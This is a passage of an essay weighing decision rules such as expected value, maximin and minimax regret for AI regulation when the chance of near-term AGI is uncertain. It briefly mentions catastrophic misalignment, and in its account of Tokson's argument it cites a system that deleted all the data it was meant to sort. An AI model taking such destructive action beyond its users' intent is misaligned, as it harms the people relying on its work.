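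Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They count as speculative the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user and causes a disaster. YR4 was also speculative in this sense, whereas nuclear war is stochastic. AGI seems to be a mixture. Whether today's methods can reach it with enough computing power is a fact nobody has yet established, as YR4's path once was. How much investors will spend, or whether a war will interrupt the supply of chips, is stochastic, like nuclear war.

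When someone must choose today, a 2% chance gets the same weight in the expected-value calculation whether it comes from ignorance or from an undecided future. The distinction does help to show when research is worth funding, and astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by making more observations.

They could also expect an answer years before 2032, but nobody knows how early the decisive evidence about misalignment will come. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it early, because organizations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and a system that took commands too literally would fail at that stage. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident partly fits this, since people noticed the problem before it did much damage, but the early tests had not caught everything.

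In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments have never waited for exact probabilities. They have acted against climate change, pandemics and the dangers of genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He adds that taking the liberal principle seriously would invalidate a great many existing laws.

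Tokson also denies that AI lacks reference classes. He breaks an extinction scenario into parts and finds precedents for each:

- **Very capable AI:** machines already exceed people in many narrow fields.
- **Misalignment:** existing systems have pursued their goals in perverse ways. One that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted all of it.
- **Extinction of a weaker species:** since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

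A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply.

Some of Tokson's regulatory precedents fit AI better than others. Pandemics have happened before and climate scientists have tested physical models, so governments had better evidence about those risks, and Tokson grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater. Genetic modification is a closer match, because it was a new technology with no record of disaster. But opponents of the rules on modified crops consider them too cautious. The precedents establish that a government may legitimately act on a risk it cannot quantify, but not that any particular rule is wise.

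If each of three estimates he multiplies could be ten times too high or too low, his product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) finds that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines the reference classes. There are relevant precedents, as Tokson argues, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they do not produce a usable probability of extinction.

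Uncertainty about the probability weakens the case for strict limits more than the case for light oversight. In the running example, justifying strict limits requires showing that AGI soon is more likely than not. For light oversight, we only need to judge that the chance is above about 1 in 300, so it doesn't matter whether it is 2% or 20%.

### When the argument for a low number may be wrong

People who put the chance of AGI soon at 0.1% usually have a reason, such as fergusq's claim that language models lack abilities that AGI would need. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument of this kind gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. A person deciding what to do must also consider the case in which it isn't. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", then:

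P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A skeptic's overall probability of catastrophe is an average of two estimates, one if their argument is sound and one if it is flawed, weighted by how far they trust the argument. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

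A 1-in-1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

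The formula can change a skeptic's decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a skeptic's argument gives AGI soon a probability of 0.1%. The skeptic is 90% confident in the argument and would put the probability at 3% if it turned out to be wrong:

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 3% = 0.09% + 0.30% = 0.39%

That is above the break-even probability of 0.33%, so the skeptic should support light oversight while still believing that the argument is probably right. The outcome depends heavily on the fallback estimate, meaning the probability the skeptic would accept if the argument failed:

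| Fallback estimate | Combined probability at 90% confidence | Doubt about the argument needed to reach break-even |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.19% | 26% |
| 3% | 0.39% | 8% |
| 20% | 2.09% | 1.2% |

The 20% in the last row is roughly the chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. A skeptic who would fall back on this estimate if their own were wrong needs only slight doubt about their own to support light oversight. But no amount of doubt would justify strict limits unless the fallback estimate were above 54%.

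Ord and colleagues argue that an error in an estimate close to zero is more likely to mean that the true probability is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, someone who is 99% sure that AGI is imminent should lower their estimate, while an estimate in the middle of the range should change little.

It also applies to the other small number in the calculation, the cost of light oversight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rules will cost 10 units instead of 1, perhaps because officials keep adding to them. The expected cost is then 1.9, the break-even probability rises to 0.63%, and the skeptic whose probability is 0.39% should again oppose light oversight. Someone who corrects only the probability of AGI will be biased toward regulation.

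Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the possible values span several orders of magnitude. The 0.39% above is such an average, since the skeptic thinks the chance is either 0.1% or 3%. Using it is still correct for the expected-value rule, because expected loss rises linearly with p, so the average is the only part of the skeptic's uncertainty that affects it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the need to allow for error, and they quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom making the same point as Ord and colleagues. But they say that allowing for error makes the final figure a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. The 90% and the 3% are both guesses in this sense. A skeptic can still make a better guess by looking at how earlier arguments about AI turned out.

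### The forecasting record

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers this result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. A single mistake about the pace of AI would produce all four failures, so they are not independent.

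The participants did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as the machines did. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, and the more accurate individuals' views on long-run risk were not distinctive. A skeptic therefore cannot use this record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. But the record does suggest caution about any confident argument that AI will not soon be able to do a particular thing.

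Later forecasts of mathematical progress were bolder but may still have underestimated its speed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts answered between August 18 and September 15, 2025, according to the panel's *Wave 2* report (LEAP, 2025), and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year later. The experts were right to call such a result likely, but a forecast of 60% by 2040 suggests that few of them expected it so soon.

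People who expect AGI soon have erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted that the best AI system would score 85% on a well-known programming test by the middle of that year. The actual score was 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by the summer of 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a year of predicted progress takes sixteen months. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, but it reported misses as well as successes.

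Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts of AI scores in 2025 were almost exactly right on tests of machine-learning research and hard mathematics, 7 points too high on a programming test, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected this later.

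The enthusiasts' errors look smaller than those of the superforecasters, who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened. But most of these questions measured performance on tests, and AGI requires more than that. A skeptic whose case depends on what AI cannot do should have lost a good deal of confidence since 2022. The record is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organizations take decades to adapt to new technology. They point out that electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. The revenue figures weaken their argument somewhat, since customers were buying AI much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

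Dan Williams thinks this record favors what he affectionately calls "the crazy AI people" over many of their critics. In his November 2026 essay, he grants that skeptics have a reasonable starting point, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and predicting the fastest transformation in human history is an extraordinary claim. But he finds none of the skeptical arguments decisive, so he says responsible skeptics must allow that the other side might be right.

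Williams attaches no number to "might", but in the running example a very small probability is enough. If the other side is right, AGI is almost certain to arrive soon, so a skeptic who gives them a 1-in-300 chance of being right has reached the break-even probability. It would be strange to call their position a serious possibility and give it a lower chance than that.

### When a probability is too small to count

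Maximizing expected value has a well-known weakness when probabilities are extremely small. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to give him an astronomical number of extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however low he sets the probability, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive. Because Pascal maximizes expected value, he hands it over.

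In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome is better than the certainty of a modest one. Most people find it absurd, but Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) because the alternatives also have unpleasant consequences. A 99% chance of saving a vast number of lives seems better than the certainty of saving one. Reducing that chance by 1% of its value in exchange for another vast increase in lives seems better again. After 1,000 such steps the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and after 3,000 it is less than 1 in 10 trillion. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the sure thing. To avoid that conclusion, one must either hold that at some step no increase in lives, however large, could make up for a slightly lower probability, or deny that a chain of improvements leads to something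 better.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton takes the first approach and proposes treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. The idea goes back to the 18th century, when the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that healthy men of that age ignore. Monton lets people choose their own thresholds and sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

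One drawback of any threshold is that it counts a risk just above it in full and ignores one just below it. The result can also depend on how someone describes the danger. With Buffon's threshold, a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster is ignored if an analyst splits it into 20 separate scenarios of 1 in 20,000 each. Ignored risks can also add up over repeated decisions. A government that ignores a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster in each of 10,000 independent decisions runs a risk of nearly 10% overall.

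Pascal's mugging is no reason to reject light oversight in the running example as it stands. Light oversight is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI soon is above about 1 in 300, which is more than thirty times Buffon's threshold. Below that, a skeptic who follows the expected-value rule should oppose it. The problem arises when someone enlarges the stakes to make up for a shrinking probability. If counting future generations makes the harms a thousand times larger, the break-even probability for light oversight falls to about 1 in 300,000. If the harms are a million times larger again, it falls to about 1 in 300 billion. A skeptic who supports light oversight only because of multipliers like these is in much the same position as Bostrom's Pascal.

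A reasonable skeptic might start to worry that acting on a risk is fanatical when its probability is around 1 in 10,000, although people often act on smaller risks. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that the average American has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a car accident each year, and nobody considers wearing a seat belt fanatical. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk that humanity should accept from AI. This limit is an incomplete guide to policy because it ignores what the precautions cost, but it does show that a very small risk can be worth reducing when the precautions are cheap.

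Most AGI skeptics are nowhere near this range. Even the superforecasters of 2022 gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Price similarly says that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". His answer relies on experts' estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject, but a skeptic can give the same answer using a personal estimate of 1% or 0.1%. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to multiplying "even a 1% chance" by a virtually infinite number of future generations. The problem there is the infinite generations, since 1% is an ordinary probability.

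A more careful skeptic might say the relevant probability is the chance that the rules make a difference, which is smaller than the chance of AGI. Light oversight prevents about 30% of the harm in the table. If that means a 30% chance of preventing all of it, a skeptic who puts AGI soon at 0.1% should give the rules a 0.03% chance of making a difference. That is 3 in 10,000, which is close to Buffon's threshold but still above it. The chance that one citizen's support decides whether the rules pass is far smaller, but so is the chance that one vote decides a policy on schools or taxes.

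The objection is strong for someone like Vasco Grilo, who estimates the risk of human extinction at 1 in 10 million. At that level of risk, more than modest spending is justified only by counting enormous numbers of future people, and he could reasonably refuse to base the decision on them. A skeptic who sees a 1% chance of AGI soon cannot dismiss light oversight in the same way, and would have to argue that it costs more or prevents less than the table assumes.

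## Avoiding the worst case and avoiding regret

Calculating expected value requires at least a rough probability, and some people think nobody can supply one for AGI. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that regulators sometimes face uncertainty in Knight's sense. He asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. The broader term "deep uncertainty" also covers disagreement about the model that would produce the probabilities.

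Two well-known rules for such cases require only the losses. Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available would have. The two rules favor different policies in the running example.

### Maximin

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, compare it to playing against an adversarial nature that always brings about the worst result of whatever people choose. In the running example, the worst loss is 1000 with no new rules, 700 with light oversight and 400 with strict limits, so maximin favors strict limits.

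All three of those losses occur when AGI comes soon, so a person who follows maximin decides as if AGI were certain to come soon. They would choose strict limits even if the chance of that were one in a billion. At a chance of 0.1%, the expected loss from strict limits is about 200 times the expected loss from light oversight.

Under maximin, it also doesn't matter how much a policy improves the worst case. Suppose strict limits caused a loss of 640 units whether or not AGI came, and still allowed 50 units of harm if it did. Their worst loss would be 690, compared with 700 for light oversight, so they would still rank higher under maximin. Society would lose 639 more units if AGI didn't come, and only 10 fewer if it did.

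Evidence makes little difference to someone who decides this way. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that when the data cannot fully settle whether a new policy is better than the status quo, maximin preserves the status quo regardless of the data. In the AI example, maximin would overturn the status quo instead, and a discovery that made AGI far less likely would not change that choice unless it ruled AGI out.

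### The precautionary principle

Maximin is one way to make the precautionary principle precise. The principle holds, roughly, that society should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts a weak version of the principle with a strong one.

The weak version comes from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A skeptic can easily accept this. They couldn't reject light oversight just because nobody has proved AGI is near, but they could still argue that it isn't cost-effective. In earlier work, Sunstein called the weak version trivial because everyone already complies with it. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that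 it does have consequences, because it requires governments to use decision rules that give guidance even when nobody knows the probabilities.

A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. For AI, this would require developers to show that a model is safe before building or releasing it, which amounts to a licensing regime. Defenders of the strong version ask for evidence that meets an agreed standard, not absolute certainty.

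Reversing the burden of proof gives developers a reason to investigate dangers they might otherwise prefer not to know about. But Arcuri, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that the two sides could share the burden. Advocates of regulation would offer some evidence of serious harm, and those who want to go ahead would have to disclose certain information. Light oversight resembles this compromise because it requires companies to publish what they know without making them prove safety beforehand.

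### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for a limited class of decisions. He imagines a choice between option A, which will either pay $100 or get you shot, and option B, which will either pay $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner generalizes from such cases with four conditions, the first three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

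1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

An AGI skeptic can grant the third condition, but the first is harder to accept for anyone who already thinks the probability is low. A person who puts the chance of AGI soon at "somewhere below 5%" is under what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, not complete uncertainty. Sunstein accepts that insisting on maximin may be senseless when every probability in the range is small.

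The second condition fails in the running example. Strict limits guarantee a loss of no more than 400, but if AGI doesn't come, society would be 349 units better off with light oversight. Few people would be indifferent to that much lost medicine and income. One reply is that some outcomes, such as human extinction, are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This would be a better argument for strict limits if they ruled out extinction, but at most they make it less likely.

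Even the fourth condition reintroduces probability. As Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has made some judgment of how likely it is.

Sunstein's own conditions are similar. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule does not cost much. In the running example, these conditions support light oversight over no new rules, since light oversight reduces the worst loss by 300 at a cost of 1. They give much weaker support to strict limits, which reduce the worst loss by another 300 but cost 349 more.

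Sunstein nevertheless ends by endorsing strong protective measures against possible catastrophes, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He presents this endorsement as a judgment that decision theory cannot settle. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away may judge that waiting is prudent.

### Bengio and the burden of proof

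Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, takes a position close to the strong version. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he says that because the case for danger is plausible and the stakes are high, people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

Bengio gives two replies to people who expect AGI only in many decades. The first is that nobody can be sure that some trick added to current methods won't produce it sooner. Most AI researchers, including him, had expected to wait decades for abilities like ChatGPT's. The second is that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to establish, so governments cannot wait until AGI is visibly close. In Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car on a twisty mountain*, he says that AGI could be anywhere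 from a few years to decades away, and that governments must follow the precautionary principle because nobody knows how long it will take.

The reply about slow institutions should matter even to a confident skeptic, because it applies even to a technology that is 20 years away. The demand for very strong evidence is harder to apply, because someone who supports incident reporting but opposes a pause has not concluded that there is nothing to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. A skeptic can accept both that burden and the demand for strong evidence, since they apply to different claims, and would then support a policy that takes the danger seriously but restricts people very little. Bengio would go further, and says it may be worth slowing down and finding a cure for cancer "a bit later".

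He also writes that decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle". That is too strong, because decision theorists disagree about which rule to use under uncertainty. Like Price, he answers the Pascal's wager objection with experts' estimates of the probability, so his answer does not address a skeptic who puts the probability at 0.01%.

### The worst cases of regulation

In his earlier work, Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralyzing. If it forbids any step that might endanger health, safety or the environment, it forbids regulation too, because regulation can also cause harm. Defenders reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answers the charge of paralysis, but someone then has to compare the worst cases on both sides.

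Strict limits on AI could turn out badly in several ways. Sunstein mentions the loss of "miracles", meaning extraordinarily good results that a new technology might have brought. Limits could also give the lead to a less careful rival. Suppose we add a third future to the running example, in which AGI comes soon and strict limits cause such a rival to build it first. Let the loss in that future be 1000 with no new rules, 700 with light oversight and 1100 with strict limits. These are then each option's worst losses across the three futures, so maximin favors light oversight. Because maximin ignores likelihood, opponents of strict limits would only have to get this future included in the analysis, without showing that it is likely.

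The result also depends on how finely the list divides the future. The 1000 in the table is an average over milder and worse futures. If extinction had its own column, it would be the worst case under all three policies, so maximin would give no reason to prefer any of them. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

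Societies also face more than one danger. Sunstein imagines a society that knows of many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and of just as many lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on preventing one of the catastrophes that it has nothing left for a lesser hazard that is very likely to happen.

### Minimax regret

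In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage reviewed a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that Savage objected to the pessimism of looking only at the worst case and suggested another rule, minimax regret. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

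For the running example, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the smallest loss in each column. If AGI does not come soon, it is 0, with no new rules. If AGI comes soon, it is 400, with strict limits.
2. Subtract that number from every loss in its column. Light oversight has a regret of 1 − 0 = 1 if AGI does not come soon, and 700 − 400 = 300 if it does.
3. Write down the largest regret in each row and choose the row where it is smallest.

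| | Regret if AGI does not come soon | Regret if AGI comes soon | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new rules | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Light oversight | 1 | 300 | **300** |
| Strict limits | 350 | 0 | 350 |

Minimax regret favors light oversight, which has a maximum regret of 300. On Chu and Halpern's interpretation, this means that a society that chose light oversight could gain at most 300 by switching after it learned which future it was in.

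An AGI skeptic has a good reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin, because it counts the losses from needless restriction. The 350 that society loses by restricting AI when AGI was not coming doesn't affect the maximin choice, but it rules out strict limits under minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary make a related point about disasters that hardly depend on what anyone decides. Under maximin, a tiny improvement in such a disaster can outweigh large losses everywhere else, whereas under minimax regret the disaster has almost no influence on the choice. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, with each cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was about 0.343 with maximin and 0.329 with minimax regret. This difference is small, and real policy problems are not random.

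The economist Charles Manski has been the rule's main advocate in public policy. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025), he argues that a policy whose largest possible regret is small is desirable because it is close to the best available in every future. He also shows that the rule favors diversification. For example, a health planner who follows minimax regret and doesn't know which of two treatments is better will give each to some of the patients.

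The running example gives a similar result if some measure falls halfway between light oversight and strict limits. Its losses would be about 175 and 550, and its largest regret would be about 175, well below the 300 for light oversight. A speed limit on closed-loop AI research might be such a measure. But half the restriction might not bring half the protection, because a single unregulated developer could cause a disaster, whereas one patient's treatment usually doesn't affect another patient.

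Minimax regret can favor doing more than maximin would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding an iron compound might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake is a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals is a loss of 5. The worst result is a loss of 17 with treatment and 12 without, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. But the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without, so minimax regret favors treating it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

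The two rules can also agree. A VoxEU article applies them to climate policy when policymakers cannot rule out that deniers of human-caused climate change are right. Both rules favor pricing carbon, because an unnecessary carbon price does much less damage than severe warming. By expected value, the price is worthwhile as long as the deniers have less than a 70% chance of being right. In the running example, both rules prefer light oversight to no new regulation, but they disagree about strict limits, which cost much more relative to the harm they prevent.

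### How firmly minimax regret favors light oversight

Minimax regret favors light oversight only narrowly. If strict limits cost 320 instead of 350 in both futures, the largest regret would be 330 for light oversight and 320 for strict limits, and the choice would change. Minimax regret depends on the size of the losses, so a skeptic who relies on it needs a fairly exact estimate of what strict limits cost. Maximin requires only the order of the losses.

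The minimax regret recommendation also depends on which outcomes the table averages together. An analyst could add a separate column for a future in which light oversight leads to a catastrophe, at a cost of 10,000, while strict limits prevent it, at a cost of 400. The regret from light oversight in that future would be 9,600, and minimax regret would favor strict limits by a wide margin.

Minimax regret has another difficulty, especially for skeptics. When there are only two options and two futures, it always gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% chance of each future. Light oversight narrowly beats strict limits because 50% is just below the break-even probability of about 54%. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat unknown probabilities as equal, and a skeptic who thinks AGI soon has a 1% chance would call 50% a large exaggeration. The exaggeration doesn't change this skeptic's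 decision, since expected value also favors light oversight at 1%. But someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose light oversight under expected value and support it under minimax regret.

### An option that nobody chooses

The best-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice even if nobody picks the new option. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide ban on advanced AI, with a loss of 600 if AGI does not come soon and 50 if it otherwise would have. (The 50 is generous to the ban. It assumes that in the second future, nearly everything the ban holds back would have done more harm than good.)

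The smallest loss in the right-hand column is now 50 instead of 400, so every other regret in that column rises by 350:

| | Regret if AGI does not come soon | Regret if AGI comes soon | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new rules | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Light oversight | 1 | 650 | 650 |
| Strict limits | 350 | 350 | **350** |
| Worldwide ban | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The rule now selects strict limits, although nothing about light oversight or strict limits has changed and the ban comes second. Maximin does not have this problem. The worst losses are 1000, 700, 400 and 600, so strict limits win with or without the ban. Expected value does not have it either, because a person's estimate of p determines whether light oversight is better than strict limits, whatever other options are available.

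Anderson and Zachary warn that this flaw lets interested parties manipulate a decision. A supporter of strict limits could propose a ban with no hope of passing it. Opponents could then propose a subsidy for AI companies, also with no hope of passing it, that would bring a gain of 350 if AGI did not arrive and a loss of 1200 if it did. The largest regret from strict limits would rise to 700, while the largest regret from light oversight would stay at 650, so light oversight would win again.

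*Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) defends the rule by denying that this kind of inconsistency matters. Manski thinks advice should help people do well in the choice they actually face, a principle he calls respect for actuality. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good profit from the available crops, and has no reason to care whether the decision is consistent with what they would have planted if offered other crops. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Manski replies that Chernoff only reported an intuition and never argued that minimax regret makes anyone worse off.

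This is a fair defense of a single choice from a fixed list, which is the case Manski mostly considers. Legislation is different, because lawmakers amend bills and the people who propose the amendments want a particular result. It would help to count only options that the decision maker could adopt. A New York legislator could leave out the worldwide ban, since New York cannot impose one, but a diplomat negotiating an AI treaty could not dismiss it so easily.

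Another defense comes from the economist Jörg Stoye, who found eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. One is a weaker form of Chernoff's demand, which says that adding a new option must not change the choice among the old ones if, in every future, some old option is at least as good as the new one. The ban beats every other policy if AGI is near, so this axiom allows it to change the choice. On this view, a society that loses 700 has more to regret if it could have limited its loss to 50. That explains why the regrets increase, but it is less clear why this should make strict limits better than light oversight, when the difference between their losses is the same as before.

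Savage himself later gave axioms for rational choice under which people must act as if they were maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude that any rule without probabilities will break at least one axiom that seems reasonable. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that every serious version of the precautionary principle also conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends his results to deep uncertainty, in response to the objection that they do not apply there.

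Skeptics can avoid much of this difficulty by using their claim that the probability is low. Anderson and Zachary describe a version of the rule for planners who cannot name exact probabilities but can set limits on them. Suppose a skeptic is sure only that the chance of AGI soon is at most 10%. For each policy, the skeptic finds the largest expected regret that any probability up to 10% could produce. With the ban on the list, the results are 95 for no new rules, about 66 for light oversight, 350 for strict limits and 600 for the ban. Light oversight has the lowest figure, and it still does if the ban is removed. The same is true for any upper limit between about 0.33% and 54%.

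Using losses instead of regrets gives a softer form of maximin, which also favors light oversight across that range. *Knightian uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects this form because it is cautious only about unknown odds. A person who follows it will still take huge gambles when they know the odds.

### What Dominitz and Manski recommend

Dominitz and Manski's paper on artificial superintelligence (first circulated in September 2025, revised in May 2026) is mainly about missing data and, despite its title, recommends no AI policy. Examples of missing data are the opinions of people who don't answer a survey and how a patient would have fared with a different treatment. More data of the same kind cannot fill such gaps, so someone has to make credible assumptions about what is missing. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI based on current machine learning will do this better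 than people, though they allow that a new approach might. No computer check can confirm an assumption about data that nobody has, so AI's success in mathematics does not refute their view.

Dominitz and Manski advise people deciding under uncertainty to first discard any dominated option, meaning one that is worse than some other option in at least one future and better in none. Almost all decision theorists agree with this, but it rules out none of the three policies in the running example. Dominitz and Manski describe expected value, maximin and minimax regret as reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining options, and say that decision theory does not rank them. Manski's preference for minimax regret is therefore a personal judgment, which he defends elsewhere.

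They put more emphasis on choosing a realistic list of possible futures. The list should include every future that people can't rule out with what they know, and no others. If a skeptic deletes the column in which AGI comes soon, the policy of no new rules dominates the other two and wins under every decision rule. But deleting the column requires certainty that AGI will not come soon, so a skeptic who puts the chance at even 1% has accepted that the column belongs in the table.

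### No-regret policies

In everyday policy debates, a no-regret policy is one worth having whatever happens. This has little to do with minimax regret, which may favor a policy that people would regret a good deal. Light oversight is the minimax-regret choice in the original regret table, yet its largest regret is 300. Even if AGI does not arrive, society will regret the 1 unit it spent.

A measure can become a no-regret policy if it also brings a separate benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate measures that also reduce local environmental problems. Suppose that incident reports also prevented 2 units of harm from existing AI systems. The losses from light oversight would fall to −1 and 698, lower than the losses from no new rules in both futures. No new rules would then be a dominated option, so even someone certain that AGI will never arrive should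 prefer light oversight.

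## Robust satisficing: good enough across many futures

Expected value, maximin and minimax regret are all used to find the best policy. Someone who has given up on agreed probabilities can also use robust satisficing, which means deciding what result would be good enough and choosing the policy that achieves it across the widest range of assumptions. In the running example, this rule can favor either light oversight or strict limits, depending on how large a loss people will tolerate.

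### From Simon's shortcut to RAND's computer models

Herbert Simon described satisficing in 1955 as a way to choose without examining every option. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain that a satisficer sets a minimum standard for each thing they care about, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that meets every standard. A person looking for an apartment might rent the first one with two bedrooms and a rent below $2,000. A better apartment may exist, but finding it would take more time.

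Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision making (RDM) around 2000. Planners already used scenarios, but usually only two or three. RAND's analysts used computers to generate hundreds or thousands of possible futures and see how each policy fared in them. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the purpose of this computing is to make better decisions, not better predictions.

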